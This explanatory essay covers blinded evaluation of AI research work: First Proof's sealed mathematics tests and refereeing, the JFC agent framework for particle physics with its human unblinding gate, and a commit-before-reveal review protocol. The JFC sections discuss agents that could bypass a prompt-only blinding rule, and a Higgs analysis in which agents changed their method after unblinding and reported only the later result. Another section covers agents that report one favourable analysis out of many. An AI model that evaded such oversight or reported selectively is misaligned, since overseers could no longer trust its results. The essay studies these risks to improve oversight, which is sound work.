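A radiologist who always keeps their first answer makes twice as many errors as one who always switches to the AI's. If the AI had made 20 errors and the radiologist 10, always keeping the first answer would have been better. But neither habit comes close to four errors, which requires the radiologist to work out which answer is right in each case.

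A fresh reader could help with that. After the Mayfield case, the OIG said the FBI should have responded to the Spanish result by giving the prints to an examiner who had not yet committed to a conclusion. A hospital could do the same whenever a radiologist's recorded answer differs from the AI's, and could withhold both answers from the second reader. In the example, this would add 22 readings per 100 scans. The hospital should not let the radiologist decide whether to get a second reading, since the vets who had recorded an answer first were less likely to ask for a second opinion.

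## Sealed answers and blinded referees for AI mathematics: First Proof

The radiology researchers could count errors because they already knew the correct diagnoses. Scoring an AI system that attempts research mathematics is harder. The system may find a published answer online, and if nobody knows the answer, experts may need days to decide whether a proof is right. The First Proof project tries to avoid both problems by using questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published.

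### Ten encrypted proofs

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, small results used to prove a larger one. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The team encrypted these proofs, posted the files on its website and promised to release the answers on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

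An encrypted file works much like a published hash, but it contains the proof itself, so the team only has to release the key. The AI systems could search the internet but could not read the answers. The mathematicians could not rewrite a proof after seeing the submissions, provided that an outsider had kept a copy of the encrypted file. The outside copy was necessary because the team controlled the website and could have replaced the file.

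But encryption hid only those files. In *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reports that an archived copy of one team member's website contained a sketch of the proof for question 1, and that a proof nearly identical to the one for question 9 already existed. The team had also tried many of the questions on commercial AI systems beforehand. It had opted out of sharing data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30.

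Sealing the answers also did not establish who had done the work or whether it was right. The team had no grading scheme and discussed the submissions on an online message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some proofs nearly impossible to check and often could not tell how much a mathematician had guided the AI. In the team's own tests, AI systems produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten questions, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct.

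### OpenAI's changing count

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six (questions 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had "a high chance of being correct", as The Sociable reports. Mathematicians pointed out possible gaps in one of the six the same day. On 20 February, after the First Proof team and other mathematicians had published comments, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew the claim about question 2. That left five attempts the company thought likely to be correct, with several others still under review. First Proof never formally graded OpenAI's attempts.

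OpenAI also disclosed how its staff had helped. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. They passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some questions they chose the best of several attempts.

The last of these can raise a score considerably. If a model proves a lemma correctly in 30% of attempts, at least one of four independent attempts will be correct 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). An expert who always recognises a correct proof can therefore raise the success rate from 30% to 76% by choosing which attempt to submit, so the score measures the model and the expert together. OpenAI acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like", and said it wanted to discuss a more rigorous test with the organisers.

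### The organisers run the test themselves

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how First Proof collected ten more questions, each with an unpublished proof of up to eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their questions with an AI system unless the provider kept no data. Before the test, they also wrote statements about how new and how difficult their proofs were.

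The statements recorded the contributors' expectations before they could know the results. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a theorem he had recently proved about paper Möbius bands. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof.

Contributors also tried the questions on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and versions of ChatGPT 5.5 less powerful than Pro. None solved any of the final ten. The batch is therefore not a random sample of research questions, so the scores do not measure what share of such questions AI can answer.

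The organisers tested four systems between 28 May and 1 June and labelled them A to D. System C was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call commercial models many times and have them check and revise the work. The organisers ran each harness on a fresh rented computer and gave it 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human input.

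This ruled out the kind of help that OpenAI's staff had given in February. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", but the models ran on their makers' servers, which First Proof could not inspect.

### Grades from referees who didn't know the system

On 4 and 5 June, 30 mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard to grade the answers. Each submission had a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors could see which system had written it. One reason to hide this is that OpenAI, whose model was in the test, and Anthropic had both donated money to First Proof.

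Two or three referees judged each submission on a four-step scale:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining objections concern style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors, which a mathematician could readily correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- *Reject*: there is no clear way to rescue the strategy.

The first two grades count as a pass. If referees were unsure how serious an error was, the editors told them to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves. If so, the submission needed only minor revisions. The editors seem to have explained this rule after referees asked where the boundaries between grades lay. Including it in a procedure frozen in advance would have been safer, because the editors knew which system had written each submission.

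The table counts the editors' verdicts, published on 10 June 2026.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| B: Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| D: Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

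Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because OpenAI server errors prevented it from answering problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that it would have earned the top grade on that problem, which may be why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best score as "six or seven". The Momus team reported that a technical fault had corrupted its run.

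An answer could pass without being complete. In problem 3, a total weight of 1 is split into pieces, and each piece is kept with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the chance of keeping at least a share p of the weight is at least p, however the weight is split. Nobody knows the full answer, and the contributors had proved only that the inequality holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for other values, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and showed that it fails for nearly all values above 1/3, but did not find the contributors' result. All three referees recommended minor revisions. They had to decide how much of an answer was enough, and in trials, judgements this loosely defined are the most open to bias.

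Systems B and C failed this problem for much the same reason. Each relied on two similar claims and cited published work that does not contain them. This looks like a correlated error, since the UCLA harness used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model. A model that checks its own work may accept the same false claim again. Castelvecchi (2026) explains in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that ProofCouncil instead had models from three companies vet or improve ChatGPT's answers. ProofCouncil passed this problem, but a single case cannot show that using several companies' models was the reason.

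### What the referees had seen and discussed

Abouzaid and colleagues do not say whether referees read the human proof before or after grading, but some had read it by the time they wrote their reports. One wrote that a submission on problem 4 contained some of the ideas in the author's solution but lacked the most novel one. A referee on problem 2 complained that a submission cited older papers on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's, writing "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". Abouzaid and colleagues note that the referee's identity can be deduced. The remark suggests that the referee was Schwartz, who had set the problem.

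A referee who knows one correct proof can find errors faster, but may also distrust a different approach or read a familiar one too generously. The results give some reassurance that referees did not distrust different approaches. On problem 5, which concerns a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil used a different argument from the contributors' and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. Whether they read familiar approaches too generously is harder to assess. Referees could have recorded a grade before opening the human proof, as fingerprint examiners mark a crime-scene print before they see the suspect's, and then documented any change.

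The referees also talked to each other. The editors allowed them to ask mathematical questions for clarification and told them to make their own judgements, but Abouzaid and colleagues do not mention requiring referees to record a grade before talking. On problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's submission deserved rejection or major revisions, and spent a long time trying to fill the gap in its proof. These discussions probably improved their understanding of the mathematics, but also meant that their grades were not independent.

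When the referees disagreed, the editors read the reports and chose a single verdict. On problem 1, one referee rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, and the editors chose minor revisions. The editors knew which system they were judging, so this step was not blind, but they published the referees' reports and their own reasoning. Moskowitz writes that the people who ran the systems were also blinded. That is hard to reconcile with the procedure, since they had to copy each team's code onto the computers, but a lack of blinding there would matter little because the programs ran unattended.

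The editors probably had little discretion to turn a fail into a pass. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referee reports to test software that checks proofs. It excluded one error-prone system, evidently Momus, and kept only the proofs that every referee had failed or every referee had rated essentially flawless. This gave 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. The three systems other than Momus had 13 failed submissions in total, so the referees seem to have been unanimous about all of them. The editors had given the top grade to five proofs, so two of those must each have received a lower rating from at least one referee.

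### Could referees recognise the system?

Each referee graded submissions to only one problem, so nobody could learn a system's style over the whole batch. The solutions to a single problem still held clues to which system had written them. Systems A, B and C all relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Momus used Gemini. The referees noticed that two of the ChatGPT-based solutions to problem 1 were alike, and they objected to odd phrases in Momus's writing, such as "structurally mandates". Momus's harness also inserted disclaimers into some of its output.

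Abouzaid and colleagues report no test of whether referees could tell the systems apart. A simple test would be to ask each referee to match the four submissions to the four systems before the systems are revealed. Random guessing gives one correct match on average. As in a drug trial, a higher score could also reflect the quality of the proofs, because a referee might assume that the worst proof came from the system with the weakest reputation.

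A leak would probably have changed few results for Momus, because several of its failures were clear. On two problems it tried to prove a false statement, and on problem 10 it invented a definition. Recognition could have mattered more in close verdicts, such as those between major and minor revisions.

### The referees knew that the authors were machines

First Proof calls its review "double blind", a term journals use when referees and authors do not know each other's identities. The animal names hid which AI system had written each proof, but the referees knew that all the submissions came from AI systems. One report on problem 5 begins an objection with "the AI incorrectly cites a result".

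This knowledge could raise or lower a grade. A sceptical referee may read a machine's proof more closely and find more errors, while an impressed one may forgive gaps. If the effect is the same for all four systems, the comparison between them remains fair, just as a strict neurologist in the Canadian trial would have marked down every group. But each system's number of passes would be too high or too low.

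The rules on citation treated the machines differently from human authors. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, even copying its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected a human's paper for this immediately. The solution passed with minor revisions because the editors had ruled that a comprehensible and correct proof could score no lower than that, however poor its citations. This rule is sensible for measuring mathematical ability, but it means a pass does not show that a journal would have accepted the work.

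First Proof cannot measure how much the AI label affected the grades, because it had no comparison group. To find out, the organisers could give the same proof to two groups of referees and tell only one group that a machine wrote it. They would also have to rewrite the proof in an ordinary mathematical style, or the second group might guess where it came from. Mixing in the contributors' own proofs would be easier, but wouldn't work with referees who had already read them.

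The lack of human submissions also undermines the claim in Castelvecchi's headline that humans outperformed AI. The humans had a perfect score by design, because First Proof accepted only questions that its contributors had already solved. Some had worked on theirs for weeks or months, while the AI systems had 24 hours for all ten questions. In a fair comparison, mathematicians would get the same unseen problems and time limit as the AI systems, and the referees would grade both sets of answers together.

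### The third batch and unrefereed results

First Proof published a third batch on 14 October 2026. *Third Batch* (2026) reports that about 30 referees again graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, but now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A correct proof with missing citations therefore no longer gets a single combined grade. The organisers also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank. This saves referees from refuting long, confident but mistaken proofs.

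According to the press release by First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. Citations were still weak, with referees finding them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

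The press release says ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. That implies ProofCouncil scored seven in June, but the June report lists six passes and one missing answer for it. First Proof may have credited it with problem 6 later. It helps to date such figures and check which count they use.

Solving two more problems is also weak evidence of progress on its own. A system with a 60% chance of solving each problem would solve at least two more in the later of two batches of ten about a quarter of the time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics co-written by some of the UCLA harness's developers, warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed. The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, so its problems may have been harder and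 the real improvement larger.

Once the answers are public, a batch loses much of its value as a test. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second batch, with nine full solutions and a partial answer to problem 3. The researchers switched off web search and kept the answers out of Ansatz's sessions. But they graded the results themselves against the published answers and referee summaries, so the score is not comparable with the scores First Proof's blinded referees gave in June.

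AI companies have announced far more results than referees could grade this way. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) groups into 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

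A Lean check needs no blinding because its result does not depend on who wrote the proof or on what the person running the check hopes to find. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original question, and Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's results.

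## AI agents that run a blind analysis and wait for human approval

In First Proof, people chose the questions and graded the AI systems' answers. In particle physics, AI agents (programs in which a language model plans work, writes code and runs it) can now carry out nearly the whole analysis, so they make the choices that blinding is meant to protect. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which agents analyse the data blind and must wait for a person's approval before they see the full result. The team, from MIT and CERN, published the paper in March 2026 and revised it in June.

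The framework, Just Furnish Context (JFC), runs on Anthropic's Claude. Moreno and colleagues gave it archived data from ALEPH and DELPHI, two experiments that recorded electron–positron collisions at CERN in the 1990s, and from CMS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A person wrote a prompt that described the measurement and the location of the data. The nine analyses in the March version took two to 13 hours each.

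### From the strategy to the full data

JFC divides an analysis into seven stages and starts new agents for each task, with no memory of earlier ones:

1. *Strategy.* An agent studies two or three published analyses, proposes how to select events and defines the signal region that will stay hidden.
2. *Exploration.* Agents check the data and simulations, and collect earlier results.
3. *Selection.* Agents write the cuts and test their background estimates outside the signal region.
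4. *Expected result.* Agents run the statistical calculation on simulated data only. They also plant a false signal to check that the calculation recovers it.
5. *Partial unblinding.* Agents repeat the calculation on a random 10% of the real events in the signal region and draft the paper. JFC then stops for human approval.
6. *Full unblinding.* Agents analyse all the data and compare the result with the expected one and with the 10% sample.
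7. *Documentation.* Agents write the final paper.

Other agents review the work at each stage. One of them receives only the prompt and the document under review, without the framework's rules or earlier criticism, so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. But every reviewer uses the same language model as the agents that did the analysis. Moreno and colleagues take some confidence from six reviewer agents reaching the same overall criticism, but the agents may agree only because they miss the same things, just as trial assessors who hope for the same result may err in the same direction.

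### What the human sees

The person at the gate receives a summary of the draft paper, the results from the 10% sample, the reviewers' verdict with any minor objections still open, and the locations of all the files. There is also a checklist with a pass or fail for each of seven items:

- The background estimates pass their tests.
- The agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable.
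- The expected result makes physical sense.
- The calculation recovers planted signals.
- The 10% sample shows no unexpected problems.
- The agents' reviews are resolved.
- The draft is ready to publish apart from the final numbers.

The person can approve the unblinding, request changes or halt the analysis. If they request changes, the agents revise the work, repeat the review and present the new version for approval. If they halt it, the analysis can resume only after somebody has dealt with the problem.

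This resembles the muon g-2 collaboration's decision to publish before it learned the clock's frequency, because the person has to judge the procedure before seeing the final number. But an agent fills in the checklist, so a person who wants an independent check has to open the files, and they have little reason to do so when all seven items are marked as passed.

The 10% sample can also reveal more than its size suggests. If σ is the statistical uncertainty with all the data, it is √10 × σ with a tenth of them. The small sample is part of the full one, so the two results typically differ by

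$$\sqrt{10\sigma^2-\sigma^2}=3\sigma$$

Most systematic errors shift both results by about the same amount, so they hardly affect the difference. In one ALEPH analysis, described below, σ was 0.0014 and the total uncertainty was 0.224. A 10% sample would have shown the final answer to within about 0.004, so the approval gate would have hidden almost nothing. For the Higgs analysis, where σ was 0.23, a 10% sample would have shown the answer to within about 0.7, compared with a total uncertainty of 1.13.

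A 10% sample works better in a search for rare events, because the sample contains few or none of them. Most of JFC's analyses measure common decays, for which physicists usually prefer a hidden offset. But an agent with the real data can write its own fitting program in minutes and bypass an offset added by software. The offset would have to be in the data themselves, as it was with Fermilab's wrong clock.

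### An instruction instead of a lock

JFC's agents have a standing instruction: "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". A setting in a configuration file starts as "false" and changes to "true" when a person approves unblinding. Before the final fit, an agent checks this setting and stops if it is still false.

The paper mentions no encryption, file permissions or separate storage that would prevent an agent from opening the hidden events early. Moreno and colleagues describe the toolkit as largely a set of structured prompts and guidance. They also report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context, such as an instruction not to use fixed font sizes in plots. An agent could also ignore the blinding instruction. Starting new agents with only the documents they need should make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

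The Dark Energy Survey also relied on trust, but its analysts worked with disguised measurements by default and would have had to take deliberate steps to see the true ones. JFC's agents are told where the real data is at the start. The JFC team could encrypt the signal region until the person approves, as First Proof encrypted its proofs, and log every file the agents open. Because the original data is public, the team would also have to block the agents' access to the online archives.

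### How close the results came

The June version compares nine quantities with published values. Most concern the Z boson, a heavy particle that helps carry the weak nuclear force. The last column gives the difference between each quantity and its published value, divided by their combined uncertainty.

| Quantity | Published | JFC | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 |
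| Width of the Z (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.4508 ± 0.0124 | −3.4 |
| Peak rate of Z decays into quarks (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 |
| Share of quark decays that produce bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 |
| Forward–backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 |
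| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 |

Eight of the agents' nine results agree with the published values within two standard deviations, but this is a lenient test because the agents' uncertainties are much larger. They are 13 times the published uncertainty for the Z mass, and more than 20 times for the number of neutrino types and the strength of the strong force. The comparison also treats the old and new results as independent, although several come from the same detector's data and should therefore agree more closely.

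The Z width, which shows how quickly the particle decays, is the quantity that disagrees with the published value. The agents' result is 3.4 standard deviations away, and its uncertainty is only three times the published one. They either missed an error or underestimated their uncertainty. But the disagreement is also some evidence that they did not simply steer towards known answers, because the published width is easy to find and the agents working on ALEPH data could search hundreds of the experiment's papers and theses.

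### The Higgs result before and after

In the Higgs analysis, the agents changed their procedure after unblinding. They were searching 2012 CMS data for Higgs bosons that decay into two tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron. The signal strength is the measured rate of these decays divided by the rate the Standard Model predicts, so the expected value is 1, and 0 would mean no such decays.

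The first unblinded signal strength was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agents had assumed an uncertainty for one background, collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. They then replaced this assumption with a direct measurement, using events with a jet from a bottom quark. Top quarks usually produce such jets, and the signal selection rejects events that have them. The data contained about 35% fewer top-quark events than the simulation had predicted, and the measurement determined their number to within 12%. The signal strength became 1.20 ± 1.13.

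For a fixed number of events, a lower background estimate means a higher signal estimate. Suppose that 1,000 events pass the selection and the simulation predicts 980 background events, 60 of them from top quarks. That leaves 20 events for the Higgs boson. If only 39 events actually come from top quarks, the background falls to 959 and the signal rises to 41. The real fit is more complicated because it also uses the shapes of the distributions in three categories of events.

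The correction was probably justified. Physicists prefer to measure a background rather than simulate it, and here the simulation was wrong by about a third. A human reviewer could well have asked for the same change. The correction also reduced the uncertainty slightly, and Moreno and colleagues disclose both results.

But the agents saw a low result, changed the analysis and obtained a result closer to the expected value, which is what blinding exists to prevent. The first result was only about half a standard deviation below 1, so it gave no reason to suspect a fault. The new measurement used events outside the signal region, so the agents could have made it before unblinding. Nobody knows whether they would have made it after unblinding if the first result had been 1.20. JFC's procedure adds to this concern, because agents compare the full result with the expected one and may look harder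 for errors when the two disagree.

In their account of the Higgs analysis, printed as an appendix, the agents give only the second result and state that it "lands directly on" the value CMS published for the same decay. The uncertainty is so large that any value between about −0.2 and 2.2 would have agreed within one standard deviation. The agents also repeated the fit with separate statistical software and obtained almost the same answer. That check could reveal a calculation error but not why the agents changed the background model, since both programs used the same one.

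Klein and Roodman would accept the change because the team disclosed it. Lyons's rule would probably forbid it, because publishing 0.34 ± 1.20 would not have made the team look stupid. The change barely affects the physics, since both results are compatible with the Standard Model and with no Higgs signal at all.

### What record would settle it

Outsiders would need to know when an agent first proposed measuring the top-quark background to judge whether the correction was justified or biased. If a reviewer asked for the measurement before unblinding and the agents postponed it, the result cannot have prompted the idea. If the proposal came after unblinding, the record should show what the proposing agent had seen and what reason it gave. The record should also list every other change the agents tried or considered, with its effect on the signal strength, because the final paper would be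 the same whether an agent tested one change or tested ten reasonable ones and kept the one that gave 1.20.

JFC already keeps a timestamped file of its stages, review rounds and returns to earlier stages. JFC-MIT, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists a separate repository for each analysis. A history of stages would help date the change, but would not by itself show which alternatives the agents rejected.

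The record should also cover the people who instruct the agents. In the March version, the Higgs analysis had an uncertainty of 5.6, did not sort events into categories and was contaminated by Z bosons that decay into muons. The June prompt is much longer and includes an instruction to use categories, two requests for strict rejection of muons, and an uncertainty of 10 to 15% for the Z background. These instructions are sensible, but the physicists wrote them knowing the result of an earlier unblinded analysis of the same kind of data, which the new agents had no memory of.

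In a cosmology framework from the Aquila Consortium (2026), the coordinating agent logs every human intervention as a correction, preference, piece of data, approval or question. A reader could compare such a log with the time of unblinding to see which instructions came from someone who could already have seen the result.

Researchers could also test directly whether the result influenced the agents, because JFC's agents, unlike physicists, can repeat an analysis with no memory of the first attempt. The team could add simulated Higgs events to a copy of the data so that the first result came out near 1 instead of 0.34. It could then repeat the last stages on both the original and altered data and count how often the agents decided to measure the top-quark background. If they chose to measure it much more often after the low result, the result was influencing their choices. The test would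 need many runs because, as Moreno and colleagues note, the same prompt can lead to very different analysis strategies.

### Agents that already know the answer

An agent that can read or remember a published value is not blind to it, even if it never opens the signal region early. JFC's second stage requires agents to collect earlier results, and the prompt for the DELPHI count of neutrino types includes the published answer, 2.9840 ± 0.0082. The language model may also have learned such numbers in training, and they are hard to remove.

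Human physicists also know the published values. The muon g-2 analysts all knew Brookhaven's result, but the secret clock kept them from seeing how close their own result was to it. Knowing the published value does little harm as long as the analyst's own result stays hidden. JFC's agents know the published value and see a tenth of the data before the procedure is final, which for a precise measurement is nearly the same as seeing the result.

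Prior knowledge also makes agreement with a published value weaker evidence of an agent's ability. An agent that copies the cuts and corrections from an old paper may reproduce that paper's result, including any mistakes, without being able to design a sound analysis itself. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge they expected the agents' methods to resemble published ones because the agents consult the literature.

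Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this problem in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to reproduce a simulation study for a proposed electron–positron collider in China. The study tested whether the quantity I₃ could reveal quantum entanglement between two Z bosons. They told the agent not to consult the published values or use them as targets. They also told it not to rescale its calculation to match a known answer, and to justify the scale from first principles. They froze the definitions, selection thresholds and statistical method before comparing the results with the published values.

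The agent's values agreed with the four published ones to within about 2%, and nobody adjusted the analysis afterwards. But the agent had reconstructed the method from the paper's source files, which presumably also contained the results. Gao and colleagues therefore call the test "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded". The final sample also reused the development sample's random seeds, so it was not a fully independent check. The 2% agreement is consistent with the agent having followed its instructions, but does not prove it.

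There is little direct evidence on how much a model's prior knowledge changes an analysis. The website OpenTrain AI summarises a paper on "epistemic blinding", in which researchers hide the names of the items a model ranks so that it must rely on the data supplied. Hiding the names reportedly changed 16% of a model's top 20 drug targets and 30 to 40% of its top 20 stocks. The names therefore seem to have influenced the rankings, but the blinded rankings were not necessarily better, because what a model learned about a gene in training may be correct and useful.

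Hiding names would not work well for the Z boson, because an agent would recognise it from the peak in the collision rate near 91 GeV and could then recall its width.

### A measurement with no published answer

In one of JFC's analyses, agents had no known earlier result to match when they used ALEPH data to measure the Lund jet plane, a map of how a quark's energy spreads into a spray of particles. Each time the spray splits, the map records the angle between the two branches and the sideways momentum of the weaker one. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider had made such maps from proton collisions, but Moreno and colleagues know of no earlier one from electron–positron collisions.

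The agents divided each of about 1.3 million collisions into two halves and found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 splittings per half. They report that they fixed the corrections and systematic uncertainties before unblinding, and afterwards changed only the input data and statistical errors. No measurement of this number had been published, so they could not have steered their result towards one.

The agents could still have steered the analysis towards an expected result. The simulation they used to correct the data for the detector's imperfections predicted 4.815 splittings, only 1.3% more than they found. None of the 57 regions of the map differed from the simulation by more than 1.1 standard deviations, though about 15 would be expected to if the regions were independent and their uncertainties accurate. The most likely explanation is that the uncertainties are large and shared between regions,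 but agreement this close is not independent confirmation. Newer simulations predicted splitting densities well below the measured one, and the agents reported the disagreement instead of removing it.

Expectations can also come from the prompt. In a separate Lund-plane analysis of DELPHI data, the physicists told the agents that one part of the map "should match NLL DGLAP predictions exactly", which are a standard theoretical calculation. An agent that found a mismatch there would have had a reason to keep looking for errors until the mismatch disappeared.

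Gao and colleagues also asked their agent a question without a known answer, whether the detector distorts I₃ and, if so, why. Using 200,000 simulated events, the agent found that the largest single source of distortion was a rule that rejects muons with too much other activity nearby. This effect had looked larger in an early sample of 1,000 events, and it shrank once the researchers applied the final definitions to the full sample.

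When a quantity is measured for the first time, there is no earlier result to be tempted to match, but mistakes are also harder to catch. Comparison with the published Z width showed that the agents' result was probably wrong, and a first measurement could not have been checked this way. On the project's website, Moreno and colleagues warn that the results have not undergone peer review or the internal review that an experimental collaboration would normally require.

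## A commit-before-reveal protocol for evaluating AI results, and where the comparison with physics and trials fails

In JFC, a person decides whether to approve an analysis after reading an agent-written summary. The older cases suggest several ways to make that person's judgement more independent. The table compares what each team hid, who held the hidden information, and what could change after it was revealed.

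| Case | Hidden | From whom | Who held the secret | Frozen before the reveal | Changes after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E791 | Events in the signal box | Analysts | The team itself | Cuts and background estimate | Forgotten cuts, if disclosed |
| KTeV | A sign and constant applied to the result | Analysts | A random number generator | Selections and corrections | Corrections, if disclosed |
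| Muon g-2 at Fermilab | The clock's true frequency | All analysts | Two outsiders | The calculation and the decision to publish | Later corrections, published with the next result |
| SNO | Numbers of added and removed events | Analysts | Not named | Methods of analysis | The calculation, repeated on the true data |
| LIGO's Big Dog | Whether the signal was real | Nearly all members | Four members, with a sealed envelope | The paper, approved by vote | The team dropped the paper |
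| DES Year 3 | True galaxy correlations | Analysts | A script | Model, tests and pass mark | New main sample and two dropped distance groups, disclosed |
| Multiple sclerosis trial | Each patient's treatment | One of two neurologists | Trial staff and the other neurologist | Each neurologist's scores | None to the scores |
| PLATO | Each patient's drug | Patients, doctors and the committee | Holder of the treatment codes | Event verdicts and analysis plan | Three subgroup categories, added after the database lock |
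| Fingerprints (linear sequential unmasking) | The suspect's print | Examiner | The laboratory | First markings, with their certainty | Limited revisions, all logged |
| Radiology (sequential reading) | The AI's finding | Radiologist | The reading software | First finding | Usually anything |
| First Proof, second batch | Which system wrote each proof | Referees | The editors | Problems and submitted proofs | None to the proofs; reports made public |
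| JFC | 90% of the signal data | Agents and approver | Nobody, since agents could open the files | Methods and draft paper | A new background estimate, disclosed |

For E791 and KTeV, the last column follows Klein and Roodman's general advice. Under that advice, a team may apply a cut it forgot if it says so, but may not adjust cuts to remove or keep particular events.

Physicists mostly hide a result. The trials and First Proof hid the source of what was being judged, while fingerprint examiners and radiologists record a judgement before they see a second piece of evidence. Reviewers of an AI-written data analysis can use all three methods, because the analysis has a numerical result, an author, and an answer the reviewers could try to find themselves.

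### Sound methods, opposite conclusions

One experiment shows what blinded reviewers of such analyses can miss. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents real data sets and four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, they told half the agents to believe one answer and half to believe the opposing one, but asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 versions of the analysis, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report.

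Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results then diverged because each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap. On the immigration question, a gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare.

Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged each of 40 reports. They did not know that an AI system had done the work or what it had been told to believe. They read a summary of the method, including the outcome, the sample and the statistical model. For 31 of the 40 reports (78%), including some from both sides, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error.

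The reviewers may have been right that the method in each report they passed was defensible, but they could not see the 99 versions the agent had tried and left out. A protocol that binds only the reviewers would miss those omissions, so it has to freeze the AI system's choices as well.

### A protocol for one analysis

Suppose a city asks an AI agent whether a rent subsidy reduced evictions, and a team of reviewers has to judge the agent's report. One person, the custodian, holds everything the reviewers should not yet see and takes no part in the judging. The protocol has eight steps.

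1. *Fix the rules.* The reviewers write down their questions, the pass mark for each and the grounds for excluding a report. They might ask whether the subsidised households resemble the others, and require the code to reproduce the reported figure to within 1%. DES set its p-value threshold in advance in this way. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) adds two useful rules: the team also fixes the consequences of each outcome, and any departure from the plan that it fails to log voids the test.

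2. *Freeze the AI's side.* The custodian records the model, the prompt, the data, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing which one to report. The agent logs every version it tries. OpenAI's choice among several attempts in the first First Proof batch shows why this matters. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, describe a similar scheme for AI research agents, in which every audit that a team starts counts, including those it abandons. They have tried it only in audits they ran themselves, and a program does the scoring, so it does not test human reviewers.

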